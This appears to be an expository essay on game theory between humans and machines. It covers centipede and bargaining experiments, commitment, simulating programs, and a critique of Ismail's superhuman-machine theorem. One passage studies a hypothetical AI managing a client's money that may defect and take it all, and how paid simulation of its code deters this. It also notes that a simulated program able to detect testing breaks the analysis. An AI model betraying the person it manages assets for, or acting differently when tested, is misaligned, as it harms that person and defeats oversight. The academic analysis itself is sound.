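Two people playing each other would average about 141 points each. The machine that always stops earns more than its partners but only slightly more than half the human average. The machine that always continues earns slightly more than the human average, but its partners finish 61 points ahead of it. A machine can therefore match the average human payoff without matching its partner's, and vice versa.

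The calculation depends on people treating a machine like a person, but *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) found that they do not always do so. In the study, 72 students played a guessing game in which three players simultaneously choose whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players would all choose 0. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Many who chose 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason well or to cooperate.

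Both models chose 50, so any number below 50 would have won. The students' mistaken beliefs did not lower their payoffs in this game. But in a centipede game, a first mover who wrongly expects a machine to stop would lose the gains from continuing.

### People bargaining with a machine

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, studied a bargaining game with perfect information at the University of Osaka. Two players divide 100 points. The first mover proposes a division, which the second mover accepts or rejects. If the second mover rejects it, they make a proposal of their own. If the first mover rejects that, the first mover makes a final proposal. If the second mover rejects the final proposal, both players get nothing. After each rejection, a point is worth 60% of its previous value to the first mover and 40% to the second.

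A selfish player can solve the game by working backward from the last stage. In the third stage, the first mover can keep all 100 points. Waiting a stage reduces their value to the first mover to 60, so the second mover has to offer 60 in the second stage and keeps 40. Waiting for those 40 points reduces their value to the second mover to 16, so the first mover should offer 16 in the first stage and keep 84.

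Each of the 78 participants played ten rounds, changing roles at random. A third of them played against each other, and the rest played against GPT-5.4. The model's points had no effect on anyone's pay for half of this second group, but could determine another participant's pay for the other half.

| | Person against person | Against a machine | Against a machine whose points could pay a person |
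|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People's acceptance of offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Average payoff of people as first mover | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average payoff of people as second mover | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered less to the machine than to other people, but almost nobody offered as little as 16. They were about equally willing to accept low offers from the machine and from people. When the machine's points could go to a person, they accepted almost every low offer, presumably because rejecting one might cost someone money.

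Averaged over the two roles, people earned 44.7 points against each other and 46.5 against the machine when nobody was paid for the machine's points. Fu and colleagues report these payoffs only for the human players, so the machine's payoffs here are rough estimates from their other figures. The machine offered 40 points in 128 of its 130 opening proposals, and people accepted 86% of its openings. As first mover, it therefore earned an average of about 52 points from accepted openings, plus perhaps two or three from later stages. As second mover, it earned about 34, judging by the average share of the total that went to its human opponents. Over one game in each role, people earned about 93 points and the machine somewhat less than 90.

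The machine lost points by rejecting offers it should have accepted. It turned down 20 of people's opening offers, and each was worth more to it than the counteroffer it then made. Those counteroffers left it with 42 points on average, which the delay reduced to about 17. People rejected 18 of the machine's opening offers, and they too always made a counteroffer that was worth less to them than the offer they had rejected. People may do this to punish an unfair offer, but an agent meant to maximise its points has no such reason.

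These results show that people can compete with one language model in one short bargaining game. They don't measure what people would earn against a program built to exploit them, or against GPT-5.4 with different instructions. The participants were mostly students, and they did not see the machine's instructions.

*Human-Algorithm Interaction in the Centipede Game* (Bigoni, 2025), registered in December 2025, describes a larger planned experiment with 1,360 online participants. They would submit strategies for the centipede game on five successive days, playing against other people or against an algorithm that moves either first or second. Three of the six treatments would use standard payoffs, and the other three would use more equal ones. The registration contains no results.

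Bigoni's main measure will be the two players' total payoff as a share of the maximum, 3,200. This will show whether an algorithm makes the pair more or less successful, but not how the players divide the gains. Comparing H and M requires each side's separate payoff, which the researchers should also be able to calculate because the participants submit strategies.

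## When one player knows the other's strategy

The people who bargained with GPT-5.4 could only guess how it would respond. A player who knows the other's strategy can work out the best reply, and the other player may gain from this too.

### A one-person decision problem

Suppose M moves second in the centipede game, and H knows that M stops at node 2 with probability 0.3 and at node 4 with probability 0.5. H can then treat M's two nodes as chance events with known probabilities, so only H has decisions to make. H works backward from node 3, where continuing is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5, which is better than stopping for 4. At node 1, continuing is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 3.45, which is better than stopping for 2.

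Backward induction would predict M's choices from M's payoffs. Here H takes those choices as given, even though M would do better to stop at node 4 every time.

### Knowing the odds and knowing the draw

If M randomises, H may know only the probabilities or may also know the outcome of the draw. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) describes a program that has scheduled vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. An attacker who watches for long enough can learn how often the police use each checkpoint, but not which ones they will use tomorrow.

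In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) measure the value of learning the other player's actual choice as the average payoff of a player who learns it each time, minus the best average payoff available to a player who knows only the probabilities.

Suppose M, moving second, always continues at node 2 and uses a random draw before the game to decide whether to stop at node 4. The probability of stopping there is 0.6. If H knows only this probability, H continues at node 3 and expects 6 − 3 × 0.6 = 4.2. If H knows the result of the draw, H stops at node 3 whenever M is going to stop at node 4, and expects 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. Knowing the result therefore raises H's expected payoff by 0.6, but it lowers M's by 1.8, from 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6 to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. M should therefore keep the result secret or delay the draw until node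 4.

### Gaining from being predictable

Even 3.8 is far more than the 1 that M gets as second mover in the subgame-perfect equilibrium. M gains because H can rely on M to continue at node 2, and often at node 4.

Suppose M stops at node 4 with probability *h*. As before, continuing at node 3 is worth more than 4 to H if *h* is below two thirds. If H continues, M expects 6*h* + 5(1 − *h*) = 5 + *h*, so M wants *h* to be as high as possible while H still chooses to continue. With *h* = 0.6, M expects 5.6 and H expects 4.2.

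M can do something similar when moving first, by continuing at node 1 and stopping at node 3 with probability *b*. H would stop at node 4, so continuing at node 2 is worth 3*b* + 6(1 − *b*) = 6 − 3*b* to H. This again exceeds 4 if *b* is below two thirds, and M's expected payoff is then 4*b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 + *b*.

| M's seat | M's strategy, which H knows | M expects | H expects |
|---|---|---|---|
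| Second mover | Always stop (subgame-perfect equilibrium) | 1 | 2 |
| Second mover | Never stop | 5 | 6 |
| Second mover | Stop only at node 4, with probability 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| First mover | Always stop (subgame-perfect equilibrium) | 2 | 1 |
| First mover | Never stop | 3 | 6 |
| First mover | Stop only at node 3, with probability 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

If M uses the probability 0.6 in both seats, M gets 9.2 over the two games and H gets 8.4. M finishes ahead even though H knows M's strategy and plays the best reply to it. In the 40-node game, M can randomise in the same way at its last node in each seat, and the totals are then 81.2 for M and 80.4 for H.

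M must be unable to change its strategy during the game. On reaching node 4, M would always prefer to stop, and if H suspects that M is free to do so, H stops earlier. Game theorists call a strategy a commitment if it binds the player and the other player knows it in advance. A program can provide commitment if H can read its code and nobody can alter it during the game, but an announcement by M is not enough.

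A commitment can also be a threat. In the earlier game between two firms, if the second firm commits to high output, the payoffs change from (3,1) to (1,3), so knowing the second firm's strategy leaves the first firm worse off.

### The theory of commitment

*Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) traces the theory to Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of two firms, in which one announces its output and the other responds. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the best strategy for one player to commit to and the other player's best reply. The player who commits is called the leader, even if the other player moves first in the game.

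In Letchford's example, two players choose at the same time. One picks the row and the other picks the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the row player chooses up, which always gives 1 more than down. The column player therefore chooses left, and the row player gets 1. If the row player commits to down, the column player chooses right and the row player gets 2. If the row player instead commits to a coin toss between up and down, the column player expects 0.5 from either column, and the row player expects 2.5 if the column player chooses right. The result of the toss must stay hidden until the column player has chosen. If the row player announced it first, the column player would answer up with left and down with right, and the row player would average only 1.5.

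The figure of 2.5 assumes that an indifferent column player chooses what the row player prefers. Theorists usually assume this because otherwise there may be no best commitment, only a series of ever better ones. In an example from *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (2022), this assumption lets the leader get 4.5 instead of 0. It is often harmless, because the leader can give up a tiny amount to break the tie. For example, the row player can choose down slightly more than half the time, and in the centipede game M can keep *h* just below two thirds.

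In a two-player game, being able to commit to a mixed strategy never hurts the leader, the player who commits. The leader can commit to their part of any Nash equilibrium, and the other player's part is still a best reply. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a more careful version, which covers cases where the other player has several best replies, by comparing all the equilibrium payoffs the leader can get with and without commitment. Committing to a pure strategy can hurt the leader, as in rock-paper-scissors. But every finite game with perfect information and no chance moves has a pure equilibrium, so the leader always has a pure commitment that does no harm.

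The leader can gain a lot by committing to a strategy. In one of Letchford's games, the other player moves first and can end the game with payoffs of 0.99 each. Otherwise the leader chooses between 0.01 for themselves and 1 for the other player, and 0 for themselves and 0.49 for the other player. Without a commitment, the leader would take the 0.01, so the other player lets them choose and gets 1. If the leader commits to the choice that pays them 0, the other player ends the game at once and the leader gets 0.99, which is 99 times as much. With other payoffs, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. But it depends on where the payoff scale has its zero, which is arbitrary for von Neumann–Morgenstern payoffs.

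Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the leader's best commitment from a payoff table. For each possible reply by the follower, they use linear programming to find the leader's best mixed strategy among those to which that reply is a best response. They then pick the best of these strategies. Payoff tables for game trees grow too fast for this method, so Letchford and Conitzer developed methods in 2010 that work directly on the tree.

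For pure commitments, their method lists the endings that the leader can bring about from each node. In the centipede game with M as leader and moving second, M can choose between two endings at node 4: stopping, which pays H 3, and continuing, which pays H 6. At node 3, H can get 4 by stopping, so H will continue only if M has committed to continue at node 4. If M has committed to stop there, H stops at node 3. From node 3, M can therefore bring about a stop at that node or a game in which nobody stops, but not a stop at node 4. Working back to node 1 in the same way gives three possible endings, which pay M 1, 3 and 5.

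If M can commit to a mixed strategy, the method also keeps mixtures of endings. M can offer H any mixture of the last two endings that gives H an expected payoff of at least 4. M does best by stopping at node 4 with probability 2/3, which gives H exactly 4 and M 17/3, or about 5.67.

Finding the best commitment in a game with *n* decision nodes and *m* endings takes time at most proportional to *nm* for pure commitments and *nm*² for mixed ones. Both results require a tree with no chance moves or hidden moves, and the result for mixed commitments also requires that there be only two players. With chance moves or hidden moves, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. For trees with chance moves, Bošanský and colleagues found fast methods that come as close to the best commitment as one wants.

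A leader can also gain by sending signals. In one example, the other player can take a payoff of 2 or stay in the game. If they stay, the leader can arrange either payoffs of 2 for the leader and 1 for the other player, or payoffs of 1 and 3. Only the second arrangement persuades the other player to stay, so the leader gets 1. The leader can instead promise to toss a coin once the other player has stayed, announce which arrangement it selects, and punish any departure from it. The other player then expects exactly 2, just enough to make them stay, and the leader expects 1.5.

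### All-knowing opponents

In *Superior Beings If They Exist, How Would We Know?* (Brams, 2007), first published in 1983, the political scientist Steven Brams used game theory to study how people would fare against a being with supernatural powers, such as omniscience. The chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* shows that omniscience can be a disadvantage.

In the game of chicken, suppose an ordinary driver knows that the other driver can foresee every choice. If the ordinary driver decides to drive straight, the all-knowing driver foresees this and swerves, because swerving gives a payoff of 1 and crashing gives 0. The ordinary driver then gets 4. An ordinary driver who did not know about the other's foresight might swerve out of caution, and the all-knowing driver would drive straight and get the 4 instead. Paradoxically, foresight can hurt the player who has it when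 the opponent knows about it. Brams found this paradox in six of the 78 structurally different games in which two players have two choices each and strictly rank the four results, including chicken.

The theory of commitment makes this less paradoxical. If one driver is sure to foresee the other's choice and respond to it, the other has all the advantages of a leader. Brams's solution lets the players move again, in turn, after their first choices. *Game theory and omniscience* objects that this doesn't resolve the paradox for normal games. The objection seems right, because adding moves changes the game.

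Brams also examined three kinds of power, including the ability to make credible threats. In 31 of the 57 games in which the players disagree about the best result, none of these powers helps the superior being, so an opponent couldn't tell from the results that the being was superior.

### Paying to simulate the other player

Kovařík and colleagues study games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do, for instance by running a copy of the other's program. In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI from the company Bobble manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, it takes all of Alice's $100,000, and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she declines.

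Now suppose Bobble shares enough of the code for Alice to test the AI for $7,000 and learn what it will do. If she always tested it, Bobble would always make it cooperate, so she would be wasting money on the tests. Both players therefore randomise in the new equilibrium. Let the AI defect with probability *p*. In thousands of dollars, trusting it blindly is worth 25(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 25 − 125*p* to Alice, and testing it first is worth 25(1 − *p*) − 7 = 18 − 25*p*. These are equal at *p* = 0.07. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, and 150 by defecting if Alice trusts blindly, so it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if she trusts blindly one time in six. Alice expects to gain $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. Simulation makes trust possible but does not guarantee it, because the outcome in which Alice walks away is still an equilibrium.

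When the price of a test falls to $1,000, Alice still tests five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble, the AI, indifferent between defecting and cooperating, and the price doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. Bobble now defects less, only 1% of the time. If a test costs more than $20,000, Alice expects to lose money, and trust breaks down.

The same thing can happen in the centipede game. Suppose M moves second and H can pay *c* before the game to learn M's draw. If *c* is below two thirds, there is an equilibrium in which M always continues at node 2 and stops at node 4 with probability *c*, while H pays with probability one third and otherwise continues without knowing the draw. With *c* = 0.3, the expected payoffs are 5.1 for H and 5 for M. M would do better to keep its draw secret and commit to *h* = 0.6, which gives M 5.6 and H 4.2.

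Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of trust games, where the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other. In zero-sum games, it can help only the player who simulates. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains that a player whose choice the opponent can predict always loses this game. In other games, simulation helps only the simulated player, as foresight does in chicken. It can also hurt both players if their cooperation depends on one of them keeping something private.

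These results assume that the simulated program can't detect that it is in a simulation, or can't act on that information. Tewolde and colleagues add that it must also keep no record of whether anyone has simulated it before.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the centipede game, both players could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, never stop. Otherwise, stop at the first opportunity." Play then continues to the end, with payoffs of (6,5), and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. The first mover can't get more than 6. If the second mover submits a program that stops at node 4, the two programs are no longer identical, so the first mover's program stops at node 1 and the second mover gets 1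 instead of 5.

Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can support any result that gives both players at least what they could guarantee themselves. In the centipede game, this includes every ending except the stop at node 2, which gives the first mover less than 2, so the players still have to agree on an ending. The method is also fragile, because a single extra space in one program makes the two differ.

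A program could instead simulate the other and copy its action, but if both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its action. If the probability is 0.1, the chain of simulations ends after ten steps on average. When two such programs play each other, the last one in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both cooperate.

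### When both players can predict correctly

If both players predict each other's strategies correctly and respond as well as possible, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player can know that the other shows heads half the time, but they can't both foresee which side the other will show, because one of them would then want to switch. Both players can foresee each other's actual choices only if the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, as every game of the type Ismail studies does.

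In the four-node centipede game, both players can be rational and predict each other correctly, but only if play stops at node 1. If both plan to stop at every node, each can predict the other correctly and neither can do better. If play gets past node 1, at least one player has made a wrong prediction or isn't giving a best response. Ismail argues that players in general can't both be rational and predict each other correctly, and that this applies to centipede games, but this isn't true in every case.

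A committed M falls into the second group. With *h* = 0.6, H knows M's strategy, and M can correctly predict that H will continue. Play gets past node 1 because M has given up the option of responding to H by always stopping at node 4. To predict H's choice, M only needs to know H's payoffs and that H is rational and knows M's strategy. This is enough because H has only one best reply, and a rational player will choose it.

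### Do people exploit a program they know?

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) tested how well people respond to a known strategy. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program. In each round, each side got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 120 and the other got 15. The program used a strategy called Grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. After each round, the game continued with a known probability δ.

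Always cooperating has an expected total payoff of 75/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start gives 120 in the first round and 30 in each later one, for an expected total of 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is better if δ is above 0.5. Since δ never changes during a game, a player should either cooperate in every round or defect in every round.

The main experiment involved 100 students and 149 online workers. They had to pass a quiz on the rules and the program's strategy, and before each choice the screen showed what the program was about to do. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ. The best strategy was to cooperate in the eight games with δ at 0.67 or 0.7, and to defect in the 16 games with δ between 0.1 and 0.4.

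Only two students and one online worker made all 48 choices correctly, and about nine in ten participants made more than six mistakes. In a later experiment with students and longer games, 3% made no mistakes. Two errors were common. More than half the participants in the main experiment cooperated at least once after defecting, although the program would never cooperate again in that game. Most also switched from cooperating to defecting during a game, apparently trying to guess which round would be the last. With practice, people made the first error less often but the second more often.

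Players lost fewer points than one would expect from the number of mistakes they made. The best strategy would have earned 4,050 points over all the games; students averaged 3,835 and online workers 3,766. The worst possible play would still have earned 2,745, so students achieved 83.5% of the possible gain above that minimum and online workers 78.3%. Sixteen per cent of the students and 29% of the online workers earned less than they would have by always cooperating or always defecting, whatever the value of δ.

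Participants made some use of what they knew. The share of students who cooperated in the first round rose from about 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Estimates from earlier experiments, in which inexperienced people played each other, suggest a smaller rise, from 46% to 56%. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking also earned more points and cooperated less often after defecting.

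The four-node centipede game would probably be easier for people, because it has a known last node and only a few numbers to compare. But Grim is also a very simple strategy, and the participants didn't have to work it out from source code.

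## The argument that no machine can be superhuman in every such game

Ismail proved that M is not superhuman if H can read M's strategy and always gives the best reply to it, and M can't predict H. But few people in Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko's experiment responded perfectly to a program whose strategy they knew. Ismail posted the first version of the paper in September 2022 and a revision in November 2023, and the journal version appeared in 2024.

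### What counts as superhuman

In the 2023 version, Ismail calls M superhuman if it meets three conditions:

1. M outperforms H in at least one game.
2. H does not outperform M in any game.
3. In every game, H has some strategy against which M gets at least the average payoff of human players.

Outperforming means getting a higher expected payoff over a contest in which the players swap roles. Ismail built on an assumption by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, who wrote in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent could probably beat a weaker one in any game that can be won. Ismail wanted a definition that also covers games without winners.

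For zero-sum games, Ismail considers M superhuman if it sometimes outperforms H and H never outperforms it. In other games, a machine could meet these requirements by keeping both players' payoffs low. He added the average condition, which compares the machine with human players, to exclude such machines.

The human average, which he calls the sample average, comes from experiments. If people have played a game *n* times, it is

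μ(*G*) = (total of both players' payoffs over all *n* games) / 2*n*.

Suppose that people play the four-node centipede game four times, and that one game ends at node 2, two at node 3 and one at node 4. The two players' combined payoffs in these games are 5, 7, 7 and 9, so the average payoff per player is 28/8 = 3.5.

In the 2022 version, instead of using a formula, Ismail required that experts in the game not judge M's strategy to be below average. The experts could be top players, or people like boxing judges who understand the game without playing it well. They would easily reject a chess strategy of capturing a piece whenever possible, but Ismail acknowledged that an average strategy is harder to identify in games that are not zero-sum. Using data makes the condition more definite and also easier to meet, because M only needs to reach the average against one strategy that H might use,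 however unlikely H is to use it.

### What the theorem assumes about H

The access assumption is that H can take M's strategy as given in every game and at every node. Ismail compares this to using a chess engine during a game of chess. Rationality means that H then chooses a strategy with the highest expected payoff against M's. Strategic unpredictability means that in any game where H has at least two strategies, H is free to choose one other than the one M predicts.

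| | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| When H outperforms M | H's actual strategy earns more than M's | H has some strategy that would earn more than M's |
| Comparison with people | Experts do not judge M's strategy below average | M can reach the human average |
| Access | H may read M's source code and copy its strategy | H takes M's strategy as given |
| Unpredictability | "Freedom of the Mind": M may not digitally clone H's brain | H can depart from M's prediction |
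| Centipede game in the proof | Ten nodes or more | Six nodes or more |

In the journal version, Ismail keeps four assumptions and calls them Superhuman Machine, Machine Strategy, Rationality and Strategic Unpredictability. King's College London's account of that version adds that H must not only have access to M's strategy but also understand it.

Access makes H a much stronger player than any real person. H could copy M's strategy in both seats, giving the two players equal expected payoffs in any game. H's best reply does at least as well for H as copying, and in chess whatever H gains M loses, so no chess engine could finish ahead of a rational H who has access to it. Garry Kasparov had no such access to Deep Blue in 1997. A machine can thus be far better than people at chess without outperforming Ismail's H. To meet his requirement of outperforming H somewhere, it would have to do so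 in a game that is not zero-sum.

### The proof

Ismail uses a centipede game with *m* nodes, where *m* is even. Stopping at an odd node *n* gives the payoffs (*n* + 1, *n*), stopping at an even node *n* gives (*n* − 1, *n* + 2), and never stopping gives (*m* + 2, *m* + 1). When *m* = 4, these match the payoffs of the four-node game. He supposes that M is superhuman and that all the assumptions about H hold, then looks for a contradiction. The 2023 proof goes as follows.

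1. M's solution to a game contains a strategy for each player. If M assigned best responses to both players at every node, the solution would be the subgame-perfect equilibrium. M would then stop at node 1 when moving first and get 2, which is below the human average.
2. Suppose instead that M moves first and stops at node 1 with a probability above 0.75. Even if H does everything possible to help, M expects less than 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (*m* + 2) = 2 + 0.25*m*. A lemma puts the human average above 0.8*m* − 0.5, which is more than this whenever *m* is above about 4.5. So M must continue at node 1 with a probability of at least 0.25.
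3. H reads M's strategy and chooses a pure best response to it.
4. M's strategy is not a best response to H's, because M can't predict H. If both players were giving best responses, the game would have to end at node 1, and the average condition has already excluded that.
5. In this game, a player who gives a pure best response gets more than the other player, unless the first mover is too likely to stop at node 1. So H gets more than M in both seats and outperforms M, which contradicts the supposition that M is superhuman.

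The lemma and the final step both contain mistakes. The calculations that show this, and the repairs suggested below, are not in Ismail's papers.

### The human average in a long centipede game

The lemma starts from the review by Krockow and colleagues. According to Ismail, the lowest mean stopping node they found in games with linearly growing payoffs was at 0.4 of the game's length. He concludes that the players get 0.8*m* and 0.8*m* − 1 at that point, or 0.8*m* − 0.5 on average.

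The lemma gives the wrong average payoff for stopping 40% of the way through an *m*-node game. The correct figure is 0.4*m* + 0.5. Whoever stops at node *n*, the two payoffs add up to 2*n* + 1, so their average is *n* + 0.5, and 40% of the way through is node 0.4*m*. In a ten-node game this is node 4, which pays (3,6), an average of 4.5, while the lemma gives 7.5.

The mistake comes from the way Ismail numbers the nodes. He writes the payoffs when the first mover stops as (2*k*, 2*k* − 1), where *k* counts only the first mover's decisions and so runs from 1 to *m*/2. He then sets *k* to 0.4*m*, which is 80% of the way through those decisions. In the ten-node game, this gives the first mover's fourth decision, at node 7, where the payoffs are (8,7).

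With the correct average, step 2 requires

2 + 0.25*m* < 0.4*m* + 0.5,

which is true only if *m* is above 10. The shortest game that works therefore has 12 nodes instead of six. (If the researchers divided by the number of endings, *m* + 1, instead of by *m*, eight nodes are enough.) This is easy to repair, because the theorem needs only one game. With 40 nodes, the human average is at least 16.5, and a machine that stops at node 1 with a probability above 0.75 can expect less than 12.

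The argument still depends on how people actually play. If everyone stopped at node 1, a machine that did the same would match the human average and there would be no contradiction. The figure of 0.4 is the lowest result among existing experiments. Applying it to a 40-node game assumes that people would get at least as far through a much longer game. Ismail cites evidence that people stop later as games get longer, which makes the assumption plausible.

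The average condition also needs to be stated more clearly. Step 2 compares M's payoff as first mover with an average over both seats. In a game where the first mover always gets 0 and the second mover always gets 10, the human average is 5, and no machine or person can reach it as first mover. If the condition applies to each seat, this trivial game makes a superhuman machine impossible.

Suppose we average M's payoffs over both seats instead. In the 40-node game, M could always stop at node 1 when moving first, and stop only at node 40 when moving second. H could never finish ahead of it. M's best possible payoffs are 2 and 42, an average of 22. This is above the correct lower bound of 16.5, so that bound does not exclude this machine, although the lemma's incorrect figure of 31.5 would.

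It makes more sense to compare M with people who also move first. A first mover gets at least *n* − 1 when the game ends at node *n*, so a mean stopping node of 16 implies that human first movers average at least 15. M gets only 2 if it always stops at node 1. To average 15, it must stop there with probability at most 0.675, so this version of the condition still requires M to continue some of the time.

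### Does the player who responds best earn more?

Ismail's final step is correct if M doesn't randomise. When M moves second, H gets one point more than M by stopping just before M would, or by never stopping if M never does. When M moves first and continues at node 1, H gets three points more than M by the same approach.

The step fails if M randomises, as Ismail's definitions allow. Suppose that in the 40-node game M continues until its last five nodes and stops at each of those with probability 0.6. H knows these probabilities. Consider H's decision just before one of the five nodes, and let *x* be H's payoff from stopping there. If H continues and M stops, H gets *x* − 1. If M continues too, H can get at least *x* + 2. Continuing is therefore worth at least

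0.6(*x* − 1) + 0.4(*x* + 2) = *x* + 0.2,

which is better than stopping. H also continues at every earlier node, because M is certain to continue next. H's only best response is never to stop when moving first, and to stop only at node 40 when moving second.

The table shows what follows, with H's payoff before M's in each pair.

| Where M stops | Probability | Payoffs if M moves second | Payoffs if M moves first |
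|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth node from its last | 0.6 | 31, 34 | 31, 32 |
| Fourth from its last | 0.24 | 33, 36 | 33, 34 |
| Third from its last | 0.096 | 35, 38 | 35, 36 |
| Second from its last | 0.0384 | 37, 40 | 37, 38 |
| Its last node | 0.01536 | 39, 42 | 39, 40 |
| Nowhere | 0.01024 | 42, 41 | 42, 39 |
| **Expected payoffs** | | **32.3, 35.3** | **32.3, 33.3** |

Here "fifth from its last" counts the last node as the first. M gets more than H in both seats. M's expected total over the two games is 68.6 and H's is 64.7, even though H has read M's strategy and plays a best response to it. M also does well by human standards, since it gets more in each seat than even the incorrect average of 31.5.

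M is also not giving a best response to H. If H never stops, for instance, M could get 42 by waiting until node 40. The example is therefore consistent with every step of the proof before the last, and H still gets a lower payoff than M.

As in the four-node game, M finishes ahead by committing to a random strategy, because H's best response maximises H's own payoff rather than H's lead over M. H could finish four points ahead by stopping at the first opportunity in both seats, but would give up almost 59 points.

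So if outperforming depends on the strategies the players actually use, as in the 2022 version, the centipede game does not show that H outperforms every machine with an adequate payoff.

### If it is enough that H could have earned more

M's random strategy does not satisfy the 2023 definition. H could still finish ahead by stopping at the first opportunity in both seats. If M stops at node 1 with probability *q* when moving first, H's lead is 4(1 − *q*). M can prevent this only by always stopping at node 1, which the average condition forbids when applied to each seat.

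This proves the conclusion without the assumptions about H. H does not need access, because stopping at the first opportunity works against every machine that ever continues at node 1. H also does not need to be rational, because the definition does not require H to use the strategy. The proof holds even if M predicts H perfectly. Two parts of the definition of a superhuman machine contradict each other, given the evidence that people do better than (2,1).

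It also undermines Ismail's claim that the theorem is "tight", meaning that any three of the four assumptions are consistent. He drops each one in turn:

- Without a superhuman machine, nothing restricts what M does.
- Without access, H responds to a belief about M's strategy that may be wrong.
- Without rationality, H may choose a strategy that lets M finish ahead.
- Without unpredictability, M might be able to program H's brain and respond to H's exact choice.

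Under the 2023 definition of outperforming, only the set without a superhuman machine is consistent. The other three include a superhuman machine, which can't exist under that definition, whatever H knows or does.

The claim may be true under the 2022 definition, but these arguments show only that the original proof fails when an assumption is dropped. To prove that the remaining assumptions are consistent, Ismail would have to describe a machine that meets all three conditions in *every* game. He also overlooks what happens to a predicting machine in the centipede game. If M and H each predict the other correctly and play a best response, the game ends at node 1 and M falls below the human average. Prediction helps M there only if M commits to a strategy other than its best response.

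### Repairing the theorem

Any repair of the argument needs something like the average condition, because a machine can always avoid finishing behind. If only the lead counts, the contest is zero-sum, as in the work of Duersch and colleagues, and M can solve any game of Ismail's type by backward induction on the difference between the payoffs at each ending. Suppose the first mover can guarantee a lead of *v*, which may be negative. M can then secure a lead of at least *v* when moving first and hold H to a lead of at most *v* when moving second, so H's total lead is never positive. This works even if H knows M's strategy, but it may give M a very low payoff.

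One way to repair the argument is to give H access to the results of M's random draws. H has this access if M uses pseudorandom numbers and H knows the seed, so that M's strategy is in effect pure.

H's expected total lead is then 4(1 − *q*), the same as from stopping at once, but H now gets it by maximising their own payoff. Since the average condition keeps *q* below 1, H outperforms M even in the stricter sense of 2022. This version also needs the assumptions of access and rationality, because an H who knows only the probabilities, or who responds badly, can finish behind. The repair fails if M makes a truly random draw at each node.

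Another repair keeps the weaker form of access but changes the game. In the exchange of favours between Ann and Bob, doing nothing pays (0,0), an unreturned favour pays (−1,3) and a returned favour pays (2,2). When M moves first and helps, a rational H keeps the favour and leads by 4. When M moves second, it can commit to returning favours with probability *h*. H then helps only if 3*h* − 1 is at least 0, so *h* must be at least one third. M's lead in that case is

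(3 − *h*) − (3*h* − 1) = 4 − 4*h*,

which is at most 8/3, or about 2.67. If M helps with a probability above two thirds when moving first, H's lead there is larger than anything M can gain in the other seat, and H outperforms M.

The average condition can require M to help that often if people are reliable enough. Suppose nine in ten first movers help, and nine in ten of those get the favour back. The first movers' average payoff is 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1) = 1.53. M can get at most 2 by helping, so it must help with probability at least 0.765 to match them. H then leads by at least 3.06 when M moves first, and wins the contest by at least 0.39. If people were less reliable, M could help less often and avoid finishing behind.

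This version also explains the source of the conflict. In 2022 Ismail argued that a superhuman machine should outperform a rational opponent and also do reasonably well among many types of people. A machine willing to cooperate as often as people do will lose points to an opponent who exploits it, but if it protects itself against such an opponent, it will miss gains that people achieve with each other. This conflict is real, although the centipede proof doesn't establish it in the way Ismail intended.

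The calculations refute one step of a proof and correct another, but they don't refute every version of the theorem. They concern the 2022 and 2023 texts and may not apply to the journal version, which has a different title and abstract and possibly a different proof.

### Policy advice

In 2022 Ismail drew two recommendations from the theorem. The first was that governments should strictly regulate digital cloning of the human brain and prohibit a superhuman AI from accessing the brain. The second was that research on such an AI should be widely, if not publicly, accessible. The 2023 version more cautiously recommends controlling access to "specific human data" and giving selected policymakers and researchers access to research on superhuman machines. The abstract of the journal version makes no recommendations. In King's College London's account of that version, Ismail leaves policymakers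 to decide how far such a system would be in society's interest.

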